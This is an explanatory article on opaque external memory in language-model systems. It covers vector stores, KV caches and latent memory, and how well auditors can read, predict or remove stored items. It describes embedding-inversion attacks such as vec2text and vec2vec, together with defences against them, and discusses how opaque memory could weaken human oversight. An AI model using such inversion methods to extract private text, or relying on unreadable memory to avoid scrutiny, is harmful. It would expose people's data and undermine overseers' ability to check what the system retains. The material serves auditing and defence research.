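# Opaque neural external memory in language-model systems

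## What counts as memory outside the weights, and what it means to read it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training sets billions of numbers inside it, called weights, which then stay the same from one conversation to the next, so the model by itself keeps no record of earlier conversations. Developers who want a system to remember a customer, a codebase or a half-finished task have to store that information elsewhere and feed it back in. They often store it as ordinary text, such as a file of notes, but they can also store it as lists of numbers that the model can use and a person can't read.

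External memory is any state that a system keeps outside the trained weights and that the model reads back later. A store is any one such memory, whatever its format. Developers are likely to add long-term memory because it is useful, according to *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. This memory might be a bank of text chunks or neural activations that the model can read and write. The choice between the two matters a good deal to anyone who later wants to check what the system remembers.

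### Tokens, vectors and attention

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Its activations are the temporary vectors (lists of numbers) it computes while processing a particular input.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer updates one vector per token, called a hidden vector, and passes it up the stack. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) writes h(ℓ, t) for the hidden vector at layer ℓ and token position t. A model with 60 layers that reads 10,000 tokens computes 600,000 hidden vectors. After the top layer, the model converts the last token's hidden vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one, and repeats the process for the next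 token.

People see the words that go in and the words that come out, but everything between is vectors. Printing the vectors doesn't help much, because a single dimension of a hidden vector has no straightforward match with any meaning or structure a person would recognise (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *The Latent Space*).

Tokens influence one another through attention. From each token's hidden vector, an attention layer computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, turns the matches into proportions that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions:

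output(t) = Σ a(t, s) · v(s), with a(t, s) proportional to exp( q(t) · k(s) / √d )

Here s runs over the tokens up to t, and d is the length of a key. The keys help determine how much weight each token gets, and the layer outputs the weighted sum of the values. A token's key and value don't change as more text arrives, so systems store them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them.

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. An embedding is a fixed-length vector that represents a whole passage. A separate encoder model computes embeddings so that passages with similar meanings get nearby vectors.

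### What systems write, and when

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a general description that fits every kind of store. An agent is a model that works in a loop, taking actions and seeing the results. It chooses an action a = π(o, m, Q), where o is what it observes, Q is the task and m is what it retrieves from the full memory state M. Three operations act on M. Formation turns recent events into candidates for storage. Evolution merges the candidates with what M already holds, which can mean resolving conflicts or discarding entries. Retrieval takes the current observation and task and returns m. Stores differ in what M is made of, which the description leaves open.

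| Kind of store | What the system writes | When it writes | How the model gets it back | Class in Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-text notes (the baseline) | Sentences, records, code | During or after a task | The text enters the context window | Token-level |
| Embeddings in a vector store | One vector per passage | When the passage arrives | A search finds nearby vectors, and usually the matching text enters the context window | Token-level |
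| Cached attention states | Keys and values for each token in each layer | While the model processes the text | Attention layers use them directly | Latent |
| Soft prompts and compression tokens | Learned vectors that steer the model or stand in for a longer text | In a tuning run, or when the text arrives | They enter the model where the vectors of ordinary tokens would | Latent, for compression tokens |
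| Compacted histories | A shorter item in place of a long conversation | When the context window fills up | The item opens the next stretch of context | Token-level if the item is text |
| Latent memory modules | Internal vectors in dedicated slots or banks | While the model runs | Layers inside the model draw on the slots | Latent |
| Test-time-updated memory | New parameter values for a small network | While the model reads its input | The network's output joins the model's computation | Latent |

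The last column draws on Hu and colleagues, who sort memory into three forms. Token-level memory consists of explicit, discrete units that someone can access, change and reconstruct one at a time. Their "tokens" are usually plain text but can also be pieces of images or audio. Parametric memory is information in a model's parameters, either the original weights or add-on sets of parameters such as adapters. Latent memory is held in the model's internal representations, such as hidden states and KV caches.

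Latent memory divides further by origin. A separate model or module can generate new vectors, as when a model condenses a long prompt into a few "gist tokens". A system can also reuse vectors from earlier computation unchanged, mostly keys and values, or transform existing vectors by pruning, merging or projecting them. According to Hu and colleagues, generated vectors can lose information and accumulate errors over many cycles of reading and writing; reused caches keep everything but grow quickly; and transformed states are compact but can be harder to interpret or verify than the caches they came from.

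In their survey, Hu and colleagues rank token-level memory above latent memory for readability. People can inspect, audit and correct token-level memory, and can trace a decision back to particular entries. Latent memory gives up interpretability for performance and scale. Hu and colleagues count its low readability as an advantage, since it offers "intrinsic privacy protection" for sensitive information. This assumes that an outsider with the vectors could not reconstruct that information, which the definition of latent memory does not guarantee.

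The classes also don't fully match what a person can read. Hu and colleagues classify both text chunks and their vector representations as token-level memory. This makes sense while the text is stored with its vector. If a developer deletes the text to save space or protect users, the store stays in the class that the survey describes as transparent, even though it now contains only numbers that a person can't read.

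Titans, a design that compresses long-range information into the parameters of a small network and updates them as the model reads, is also hard to classify. The survey defines latent memory as excluding dedicated parameter sets, yet files Titans there because the network produces latent vectors when the model uses it. It files MAC, a system that compresses each new document into a compact "modulation" and keeps the results in a memory bank, under parametric memory, although a bank with one entry per document looks a lot like a store. For reading a memory, it seems more useful to ask what the system writes and whether it keeps writing after training. By that standard, Titans and MAC both keep external memory, while an adapter that a developer trains once and then freezes counts as part of the weights.

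Hu and colleagues also separate agent memory, which persists and develops across tasks, from "LLM memory", which covers techniques for lengthening a model's working context, such as extensions of the KV cache. This distinction matters little here. An auditor has reason to care about both, because even a cache that lasts ten minutes can hold the information that changed the model's answer.

### Three tests of readability

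People who call a store readable may have any of three abilities in mind.

Recovery is the ability to reconstruct, fully or partly, what went into the store, given the store and perhaps the model that wrote it. In the notation above, this means working back from M to the events that formed it. Partial recovery is common and needs careful description, because someone who can recover the topic of a passage may still be unable to recover a name or a dose.

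Prediction is the ability to tell in advance, from the contents of the store, how the agent's action will differ from what it would have done with the store empty or with some other entry in place. It concerns the step from m to a, and recovery doesn't determine whether it is possible.

Removal is the ability to find the item that carries a particular piece of information, delete it, and know that the information is gone and the rest of the system's behaviour is unchanged.

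A store can pass a test for deletion but fail one for readability. For example, a clerk can delete the embedding of a customer's letter by its record number and know that no search will return it again, without being able to reconstruct a word of the letter.

Plain text doesn't do perfectly on these tests either, so it works better as a baseline than as an ideal. It passes recovery almost by definition. Removal is usually easy, but the evolution step can copy a fact into three summaries before anyone asks to delete it, and deleting the original note then achieves little. Plain text is weakest on prediction, because a reader can understand a note such as "be careful with the Friday release" and still not know what the agent will do on Friday. It is therefore useful to measure how much worse an opaque store does than a text file would on the same test.

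How much someone can learn about a memory store also depends on their access to it. A company that runs both the model and the store can replay a session with one entry removed and see what changes. A customer who receives only an opaque item from that company can't do this, and neither can an investigator who arrives after someone has erased the store.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, instead judge a step by its origin. Roughly, a step counts as readable if the model learned to produce it by imitating human-made material, and if nobody has since added outputs without such an origin or turned the tokens into a code for some other kind of data. Text memories and text summaries of a long session qualify, and opaque memories don't. Reasoning text that has degenerated into gibberish during training also qualifies. They accept this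 because they want a standard that a developer can apply before training starts. Their rule covers only whether people can normally read that kind of store, so the three tests are still needed to establish whether anyone can read a particular one.

### Tools for examining vectors

Researchers have built several methods for finding out what a model's internal vectors contain. Four of them recur.

- A probe is a small classifier that someone trains to detect one property from a model's internal vectors, such as whether the text is in French.
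- A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a vector as a few active features from a large dictionary, each ideally with one meaning.
- Activation patching replaces one internal vector with another, often from a different run, to see whether the output changes.
- A verbaliser is a model that someone trains or prompts to describe an internal vector in words.

Probes, sparse autoencoders and verbalisers all help with recovery, but each is limited. A probe, for example, detects only the property it was trained to detect. Activation patching helps with prediction because it measures whether a vector affects the model's behaviour, but it doesn't reveal what the vector means. No tool on the list can remove an item. At best, the tools help someone find the item to remove and check the model's behaviour afterwards.

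Verbalisers are the newest of the four and the easiest to over-trust, because their output is fluent prose. Early methods such as Patchscopes and SelfIE insert the vector into a model not trained for the task and prompt it for a description. Later methods, such as *Activation Oracles* (2025), train a model to do this. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) attributes the appeal of verbalisers to their ability to describe what they find freely, whereas the methods that preceded them predict a label from a fixed list or isolate one feature at a time. In the tests for that system, the verbaliser receives a question and vectors that an adapter derives from the activation, but never the source text. A correct answer must therefore come either from the vector or from guessing, which language models do well.

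One way to check a description, used in natural language autoencoders, is to train a second model to rebuild the original vector from it. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) relays a caution that the rebuilt vector can match well even when the description conveys only the gist, or when the two models share a private code. A good match therefore doesn't confirm the individual claims in the description. This caution matters more for a memory store, where an auditor often cares about one specific claim, such as whether the system has kept a password.

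### The white-box argument

Readable stores matter to AI safety partly because of an argument for optimism in *AI pause will likely backfire*, published in September 2023 by the AI researcher Nora Belrose. Belrose argues that nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt, so safety depends on a feedback loop of noticing a problem, choosing a correction and applying it. This loop works poorly with people and animals. EEG and fMRI scans pick up only coarse traces of neurons firing, and electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Parents have to shape their children's behavior from outside, with role models, rewards and punishments.

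Developers of a neural network can read and change all of its internals. They can run backpropagation, an algorithm that computes the direction in which to change all the weights to improve performance fastest on any measure they specify. Repeatedly computing this direction and moving the weights slightly along it is called gradient descent. Belrose considers it "almost impossible to trick". The calculation includes everything the network computes, and gradient descent tends to produce the simplest solution that performs well, so a secret plan that doesn't improve performance should tend to disappear.

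Belrose made this argument about weights and activations. How far it applies to external memory depends on which part of it supports the conclusion, and a dispute from December 2023 helps clarify this. *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, responded to a follow-up essay by Belrose and Quintin Pope. Byrnes wanted everyone to drop the terms "white box" and "black box" and agree on two facts. The first is that anyone who trains a language model can view every weight and activation and run gradient descent on the weights. The second is that if the model outputs "apple" after some prompt, finding a satisfying intuitive explanation for why it didn't output "banana" might take decades of work, whereas aircraft designers could probably explain quickly why a plane pitches left in thin air.

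A developer who hosts a vector store or a KV cache can view and overwrite every number in it, as with weights. Passing the three tests requires more than this access.

Belrose's argument, though, doesn't require developers to understand what they see. In the comments on Byrnes's post, Belrose replied that the argument holds very widely, as long as developers align the AI by some kind of white-box optimisation and don't rely on carrots, sticks and prompts. On this version, an unreadable store is not in itself a counterexample. The difficulty is that gradient descent shapes the weights before release, with whatever the store contained during training, but after release the store fills with material that no training step has adjusted. This material changes what the system does while the weights stay fixed. A developer could often compute gradients for the stored vectors too, but would first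 have to know that something in them was wrong.

In the same exchange, Byrnes objected to Pope and Belrose's argument that developers can reset an AI's "memories" before each experiment, so that the experiment is perfectly reproducible and the AI can't adapt to the people studying it. He said this fails for an AI that learns continuously, because reading the morning newspaper changes its weights and makes all the earlier experiments invalid or at least open to question. Belrose replied that the experiment could include the learning, by letting the AI learn for a while in different environments and seeing what happens. Another commenter thought Byrnes had overstated the problem, since someone who had studied a person closely for a year wouldn't have to start again after that person read one newspaper. Byrnes agreed about the newspaper but said the better comparison was with how a person's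 values can change over years.

External memory sits somewhere between these positions. It supports Belrose's position on one point, because a developer can copy a separate store, restore the copy and run the same test again, which nobody can do with a brain. But a store could reach far too many states after a year of use to test them all. A reviewer can read real examples from a text store and pick out the worrying ones, but doesn't know which states of an opaque store deserve a test, so being able to repeat tests is less useful there.

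### Text for now

How pressing this is depends on what kind of memory deployed systems use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, addressed the question in May 2026 in *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues. The paper draws on 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, government, NGOs and universities, and treats memory architectures as one of five sources of evidence about what a system is doing, along with its behaviour, its written reasoning, its internal activations and training for honesty. Taylor writes in a posted summary that current AI systems store memories in text, which supports oversight, but that future ones might use less interpretable formats such as vector memory, or keep updating their weights between sessions. The institute would like developers to keep memory in text where they can.

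This is a forecast of what might happen, and the experts disagreed on the closely related question of whether models that reason in hidden vectors will displace those that reason in text. Researchers do have reasons to move away from text, however. Yu and colleagues report that they hope working in vectors will reduce redundancy, remove the need to express every intermediate state as a word, speed up processing, and preserve more fine detail. The fallback of examining model internals is also limited. According to Taylor's summary, simple tools such as linear probes are starting to enter production use, but more advanced methods aren't yet mature enough for broad safety-critical work. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the blog post that accompanied the report, describes today's oversight as relying on contingent properties.

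The institute's observation needs qualifying because opaque state is already common in deployed systems. Transformer services routinely keep a KV cache while they generate text, and many systems search their text notes by embedding. Usually the prompt or note behind these vectors still exists as text, so a developer who distrusts the vectors can discard and recompute them. A memory that the model writes directly from its own hidden vectors has no original text from which to recompute it.

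## Recovering text from the embeddings in a vector store

Each vector in a vector store is computed from a passage of text. The recovery test therefore has a definite answer here, because someone with only the vector either recovers that passage or doesn't.

These stores commonly serve retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes roughly the following process.

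1. The system cuts each document into chunks. Large chunks can bury the main idea, and small ones can break up the meaning.
2. An encoder turns each chunk into one vector.
3. The system saves the vector, with an index entry that points to the chunk.
4. When a user asks a question, the encoder turns the question into a vector too.
5. The system compares this vector with the stored ones and picks the k nearest. A second model, called a reranker, may then reorder them.
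6. The system follows the index to the original text of the winning chunks and puts that text in the prompt.

The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|), which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

Because the last step needs the text, many deployments store it with the vector. An auditor can then read the text and run it through the encoder again. If the result matches the stored vector, the auditor doesn't need to recover the text by inverting the embedding.

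Inversion matters when the text is missing or suspect. A company may send only its vectors to a hosted database, which returns the index number of the best match and never holds the documents. Someone may have deleted the text and left the vectors behind. Or the text, when re-encoded, may not match the stored vector, and an auditor would want to know what text the vector came from.

### How vec2text works

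Early attempts at inversion recovered, at best, a rough list of the words in a passage. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, set out to recover the whole passage in order. Given a stored vector e and an encoder φ, they look for the text whose own embedding comes closest to e:

x̂ = argmax over x of cos( φ(x), e )

Trying every possible text to find the one that produced an embedding is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^144 sequences of 32 tokens. The vec2text method trains models to search efficiently.

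1. Embed a large collection of ordinary text, to get millions of pairs of passages and vectors. One version used 5 million Wikipedia passages, each cut to 32 tokens.
2. Train a language model, the inverter, to produce the passage when given the vector. Its output for the stored vector is the first guess.
3. Run the guess through the encoder.
4. Give a second model, the corrector, four things: the stored vector, the guess's vector, the difference between the two, and the words of the guess. A small network first stretches each of the three vectors into 16 token-sized ones, so that a transformer can take them in.
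5. The corrector writes a new guess. Repeat from step 3, up to 50 times.

The strongest version uses beam search, which keeps several candidate texts in each round, choosing those whose embeddings lie closest to the target. The method requires only the ability to submit text to the encoder and get vectors back, which is cheap. In 2023, Morris and colleagues put the price of embedding 5 million documents of 70 tokens each at $35.

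One of their examples is a sentence about the German glass artist Nabo Gass, born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the artist born on 11 August 1974 in Erlangen, with a cosine similarity of 0.85. The second had 18 August 1954 in "Egeland", and the similarity was already 0.99. The third had the right date and town but lacked a comma, and the fourth was exact.

Nearly all of the exact recoveries depend on repeated correction. In one comparison, 50 rounds recovered 52% of passages exactly when the corrector could use the embedding of its latest guess, and 4.2% when it couldn't. The starting point hardly mattered, so the text seems to come from the vector rather than from a lucky first guess. Starting from random tokens, the method still recovered 50% of passages after 20 rounds, compared with 51.6% from a proper first guess.

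### How much it recovers

Morris and colleagues used 50 rounds and beam search to recover 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly from the embeddings of GTR-base, an openly available encoder. From the embeddings of OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, they exactly recovered 60.9% of passages at 32 tokens but only 8% of web passages averaging 81 tokens. Most of the individual words in the web passages were still right, with an overlap score between recovered and true tokens of 84 out of 100. The overlap score fell to about 52 on news articles cut off at 128 tokens, a kind of text absent from the training data.

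On hospital notes with invented names in place of the patients' real ones, the method recovered 26% of the 32-token notes exactly but 89% of the full names. Embeddings can therefore leak sensitive details even when most notes are not recovered exactly.

Because these results were surprising, Seputis and Langerak (2025) reran the experiments with the released models in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*. They got 94% where the original had 92%, and 8.1% on the 81-token passages where the original had 8%. On 32-token passages embedded with ada-002, however, they recovered only 4.8%, compared with 60.9% in the original. The inverter for that length had not been released, so they used the one for passages of up to 128 tokens. An inverter for the right encoder and kind of text can evidently still fail if it was trained on texts of a different length.

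Their scores on unfamiliar kinds of text were also lower for several datasets. On biomedical abstracts, for example, they measured a BLEU score of 8.6, where Morris and colleagues had reported 22.8. (BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, from 0 to 100.) They suspect the original work used different versions of the model, and they found that some of its tests covered as few as 90 samples.

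Seputis and Langerak then tested the inverters on passwords from a 2015 leak, which offer much less context than a sentence. The ada-002 inverter recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones, although it hadn't been trained on passwords. The GTR inverter recovered none, and the researchers couldn't establish why.

Newer commercial encoders are not obviously safer. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR-base for comparison. They tested 800 samples of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories, and allowed up to five correction steps without beam search across candidate texts. The table gives the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and stray spaces.

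| Kind of text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Short code snippets | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

The 9% for GTR-base on Wikipedia is consistent with the earlier 92% because this attack was much lighter. The inverters were also trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, and a text of 60 to 80 characters is far shorter. Given what Seputis and Langerak found about length, an inverter trained on texts closer to that length might well do better.

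There are also reasons to read the highest figure cautiously. The health-related texts are questions people typed to a chatbot, selected by keyword, not medical records. Many follow a stock pattern such as "What are the symptoms of…", which a language model can partly complete alone. Elaasar and Lopes didn't run the attack with a shuffled or missing embedding, so the results don't show how much of the 47.4% came from the embedding. They trained each model once and give no error bars. They also didn't measure how often the recovered text preserved names and numbers, which an auditor would most want to know.

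### Attacks that need less access

Elaasar and Lopes needed about 62 hours on five GPUs to train vec2text for text-embedding-3-small, and they had to know which encoder had produced the vectors. Later methods relax one requirement or another. The table follows the comparison in *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) and adds a last row for a method that the comparison omits.

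| Method | Queries to the target encoder | What else the attacker needs | Training beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2text (2023) | Yes | Many pairs of text and vector | An inverter and a corrector |
| TEIA (2024) | No | A few leaked pairs of text and vector | A substitute for the encoder |
| ALGEN (2025) | Yes | A few leaked vectors | A text generator for the attacker's own encoder |
| ZSInvert (2025) | Yes | The target vector | None |
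| Zero2Text (2026) | Yes | The target vector | None |
| vec2vec (2025) | No | Tens of thousands of vectors from the same encoder | A translator between encoders |

In ALGEN, the attacker first trains a generator on public text to turn embeddings from their own encoder back into words. They then fit a linear map from the target encoder's embedding space to their own. Fitting the map takes only a few pairs of text and embedding, which anyone with access to the target encoder can make by submitting text to it.

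Zero2Text uses an ordinary language model to propose sentences, so it has no generator to train. A linear map between the two embedding spaces helps to score the sentences. The attack updates this map as the target encoder returns embeddings, so the scoring improves during the attack.

ZSInvert also uses an ordinary language model. It produces a rough candidate text and then repeatedly rewrites it, favouring wordings whose embeddings are closer to the target embedding.

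An attacker who wants to query the target encoder must first identify it. Raelijohn and colleagues show that search results can reveal the encoder, assuming that the documents are public and the encoder is on a list of candidates. The attacker sends a question to the target system, runs the same question through each candidate, and rules out every candidate that returns a different set of documents. In a test with 13 encoders and three documents per search, 1,249 of about 7,400 ordinary questions were each enough to identify the right encoder. Strings of random letters also worked. An operator can hinder this by withholding weak matches, but the effect on search quality depends heavily on the encoder. A similarity threshold of 0.6 did not affect the search results of e5-large-v2, but it reduced the share of relevant passages that LaBSE found from 54% to 2%.

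### Translating vectors from an unknown encoder

An investigator may have a copy of a vector store without the original text or the encoder, and without knowing which encoder was used. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this case, called vec2vec. It translates the unknown vectors into the space of an encoder that the investigator does have, where existing inversion tools can work on them.

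The idea depends on a conjecture that encoders with similar training arrange texts in much the same pattern, even though the numbers in their embeddings look unrelated. If so, someone could align two encoders' patterns without knowing which points correspond.

The translator has an input adapter A and an output adapter B for each encoder, with a shared network T between them. To translate from encoder 1 to encoder 2, it computes

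F₁(u) = B₂( T( A₁(u) ) )

Other networks, called discriminators, are trained alongside the translator to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator learns to produce vectors that they can't distinguish. That alone doesn't guarantee that a vector about football becomes another vector about football, so Jha and colleagues add three constraints. A vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own encoder's space should return unchanged, as should one that makes a round trip through the other encoder's space. The similarities between pairs of vectors should also stay the same after translation. In a test on one pair of encoders, the translator couldn't match vectors at all when any one of several components was removed, including the round-trip constraint and the one on pairwise similarities.

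Training used a million 64-token passages per encoder, with no passage shared between encoders. On new passages of the same kind, the translated vector was closer to its true counterpart than to any other of the 8,192 candidates 82% to 100% of the time. On hospital records, the rate was only 1% to 60% for pairs of encoders built on different base models.

To recover text, Jha and colleagues ran an existing inversion tool on the translated vectors of 50 emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. For the best pairs of encoders, the output revealed information about 80% of the emails. The test was lenient, because it only asked a language model, GPT-4o, to answer yes or no to whether the reconstruction leaked "any information" about the original. One email to a man called John about the trades for 1 March 2002 came back as a fragment about future transactions and "John G". A notice about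 an expense report came back as something about an expense statement, with a garbled date.

The vec2vec method recovers topics and sometimes a name or a company, but not the wording. A separate test compared each hospital record's translated vector with the embeddings of 2,673 disease descriptions to find the diseases in the record. When the encoders had different base models, at least one correct description was among the top ten for 9% to 36% of records. The range was 76% to 100% when the records were embedded with the same encoder as the descriptions and needed no translation.

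The method also needs a large store. In one test, 10,000 vectors from the unknown encoder gave 1% correct matches, 50,000 gave 81% and a million gave 92%. Training usually took between one and seven days on a GPU, and it often failed. For a pair of unrelated encoders, only 3 of 15 training runs reached 80% accuracy within a fixed number of passes through the data. A personal assistant's memory of a few thousand entries is probably too small for this method at present.

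### How much an embedding can hold

A single embedding has enough capacity to encode a short passage word for word. A GTR-base embedding has 768 numbers, so at 16 bits each it can hold 768 × 16 = 12,288 bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 32,000 takes log₂(32,000) ≈ 15 bits, so 32 tokens take about 480 bits, roughly 1/25 of the embedding's capacity. Beyond about 820 tokens, some different token sequences would have to share an embedding, and no method could always tell them apart.

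This sum gives only an upper limit. An encoder that gave every text the same vector would also have 12,288 bits of room, but nobody could recover anything from it. Real encoders learn to group texts by meaning, a task that depends little on distinguishing 40 mg from 50 mg. Even so, they seem to preserve a good deal of detail in practice. Morris and colleagues looked for different texts with indistinguishable embeddings and found no evidence that these interfered with recovery, at least for the short passages they tested.

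A vector can determine its text even when an inverter fails to recover it. The GTR-base inverter recovered no passages exactly on its first guess, but recovered 92% exactly after correction with beam search, working from the same vectors. A failed recovery therefore doesn't prove that a store lacks a passage, and the poor results on code don't show that the vectors lack the code.

### Noise and other defences

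Inversion depends on fine detail in the vector, while search mostly needs the rough direction. An operator can try to destroy the detail and keep the direction, most simply by adding random noise of size λ to each number before storing it. Morris and colleagues measured how this noise affects search and vec2text with ten correction steps, for texts of up to 32 tokens. They scored search quality with NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

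| Noise λ | Search quality | Reconstruction (BLEU) | Information ceiling (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 | 12,288 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 | about 3,970 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 | about 1,460 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 | about 68 |

At λ = 0.01, reconstruction collapses and search loses only 2% of its quality, which looks like an excellent bargain. The last column suggests some caution. It applies Shannon's formula for a noisy channel to a vector of length one with 768 entries:

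ceiling = (768 / 2) · log₂( 1 + 1 / (768 λ²) )

With λ = 0.01, this leaves about three times the 480 bits that a 32-token passage needs. The noise defeated an inverter trained on clean vectors, but the ceiling doesn't rule out recovery by one trained on noisy vectors, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that such training might help. By λ = 0.1, too few bits remain for 32 arbitrary tokens, but search has also stopped working.

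Rounding is another option, and it needs no tuning. Seputis and Langerak stored each number in 8 bits. On five datasets, search quality changed by at most 0.005, while the recovered text's BLEU score fell from 36–63 to 16–27. A rounded embedding still has 768 × 8 = 6,144 bits, almost 13 times what 32 tokens need, so limited capacity can't explain the drop.

The size of the drop is puzzling. In a vector of length one whose largest entry is 0.2, this kind of rounding moves each entry by less than 0.001, but in the original experiments noise of 0.001 lowered vec2text's score by only a tenth. Unusually large entries or some detail of the implementation might explain the difference, but the test is worth repeating before relying on rounding for protection. Seputis and Langerak didn't try training an inverter on rounded vectors, and they warn that an attacker could.

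One proposed defence multiplies every vector by a secret number. This changes only the vector's length, so an attacker can undo it by rescaling every vector to length one, as Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*.

Feng and colleagues propose storing embeddings of questions that a document could answer, instead of the document's own embedding. A language model writes the questions, and the system picks ten varied ones and stores their embeddings in shuffled order. It keeps a separate list of which question belongs to which document. When a user's query matches one of these "shadow queries", the system uses the list to find the document. Someone who inverts a stored vector recovers a question rather than the document.

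Shadow queries were compared with noise of 0.01 on ten datasets, with documents cut to 32 tokens. Recovery was scored with ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words that runs from 0 to 1. Without a defence, the average score was about 0.91. Noise lowered it to about 0.40, and shadow queries lowered it to 0.27. When the attacker knew exactly how the defence worked and combined several vectors, the score for shadow queries rose to 0.34. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because a useful question shares words with the document that answers it.

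Shadow queries improved search results on scientific claims, but on a collection of debate arguments they lowered the share of relevant documents in the top ten from 66% to 55%. Noise lowered the share only to 64% on the same collection. Shadow queries also require ten vectors per document instead of one, and a language model to write the questions.

None of these defences eliminates the risk, so operators still have to control who can copy the store. Morris and colleagues recommend giving embeddings the same protection as the text. A company that erases a customer's letter but keeps its embedding may still hold much of the letter's content.

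### What an auditor can rely on

An auditor can use the same methods as an attacker, often with the operator's help in identifying the encoder. But an auditor may need one particular detail, whereas an attacker benefits from a reconstruction that is mostly right. Inverters produce fluent text whether or not the details are correct. In one hospital note, Morris and colleagues recovered the name Rhona Arntson as "Rhona Arpson". In an illustrative example from Elaasar and Lopes, a question about the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults comes back as one about its symptoms and treatment. A reader could not detect either mistake from the wording of the reconstruction.

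An auditor can partly check a reconstruction by re-encoding it and comparing the result with the stored vector. If the two match exactly, the auditor can be fairly confident that the text is right, because different texts rarely share an embedding. A near match is much weaker evidence, because a reconstruction can score high and still get details wrong. One reconstruction of the Nabo Gass sentence reached a similarity of 0.99 with the wrong birthday and town. If the operator has added noise to the stored vector or rounded it, even the correct text won't match exactly.

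An auditor with a specific suspicion can write out candidate versions of a sentence, one for each possible dose or name, embed them, and see which is closest to the stored vector. This should work best when the rest of the passage is already known, because errors in other words could easily affect the vector more than a single digit does.

This requires an inverter that suits the encoder and the length of the chunks, and a working copy of the encoder for re-encoding guesses. If the provider has withdrawn the encoder, the auditor may have to use a method like vec2vec and recover only topics. Long chunks are also a problem. Popular encoders accept thousands of tokens, but Morris and colleagues tested nothing beyond 128, and exact recovery was already rare at 81.

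## Why a vector store returns one item and not another

An auditor can read every item in a vector store and still not know which ones the search will return to the model. For example, a note that Ana got a rash after taking penicillin can protect her only if the search returns it when someone asks about antibiotics.

An auditor can run the search for a known question, but it is hard to predict the result for a question nobody has asked yet. An item's rank depends on the question, the encoder and every other item in the store, so a note that ranks third today can drop out of the top five next month without anyone editing it.

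One crude summary is a retrievability score, which *From Topology to Retrieval* (2025) computes by running a set of queries and counting how often a document ranks in the top ten or so. The score varies between embedding models even for the same queries. An operator could compute it from a log of real queries. A note that scored zero over a year of real queries probably had no effect on the model through search, even if its text is alarming.

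### How an encoder learns what belongs together

The encoders that fill vector stores are mostly bi-encoders, which encode the passage and the query separately. Developers train them on queries paired with passages that answer them, using a contrastive loss, which rewards the encoder for placing a query closer to its own passage than to other passages. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, write a common version, InfoNCE, roughly as follows:

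loss = −(1/M) Σᵢ log [ Σ_r exp( sim(qᵢ, d_r) / τ ) / Σ_k exp( sim(qᵢ, d_k) / τ ) ]

M is the number of queries, r runs over the passages relevant to query i, and k runs over all the passages being compared, which in ordinary training are usually those in the same batch. The fraction is the share of the total that goes to the right passages, and the loss is zero when they get all of it. The temperature τ sets how much small differences in similarity count. *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026), a study of product search, starts with τ = 0.07. At that value, a right passage with similarity 0.8 and a single wrong one with similarity 0.7 get shares of about 81% and 19%.

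The encoder learns what counts as relevant from these pairs. If they came from web searches, it has learned to match questions with passages that answer them, and this may not be the kind of match an agent needs when it looks for a memory halfway through a task.

The loss also explains why nobody can read an embedding one number at a time. It depends on the vectors only through their similarities, so it gives no single coordinate a meaning of its own. Multiplying every query and passage vector by the same rotation matrix R changes the coordinates, but (Rq) · (Rd) = q · d, so the loss and all search results stay the same. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, add that encoders represent more concepts than they have dimensions, with each concept spread over many coordinates that it shares with other concepts.

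### Breaking embeddings into features

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions that do have a meaning. It computes a long list of feature strengths z from an embedding x, keeps only the k largest, and rebuilds the embedding from those:

z = TopK( W₁x + b₁ ),  x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. Each column of W₂ is then the direction of one feature.

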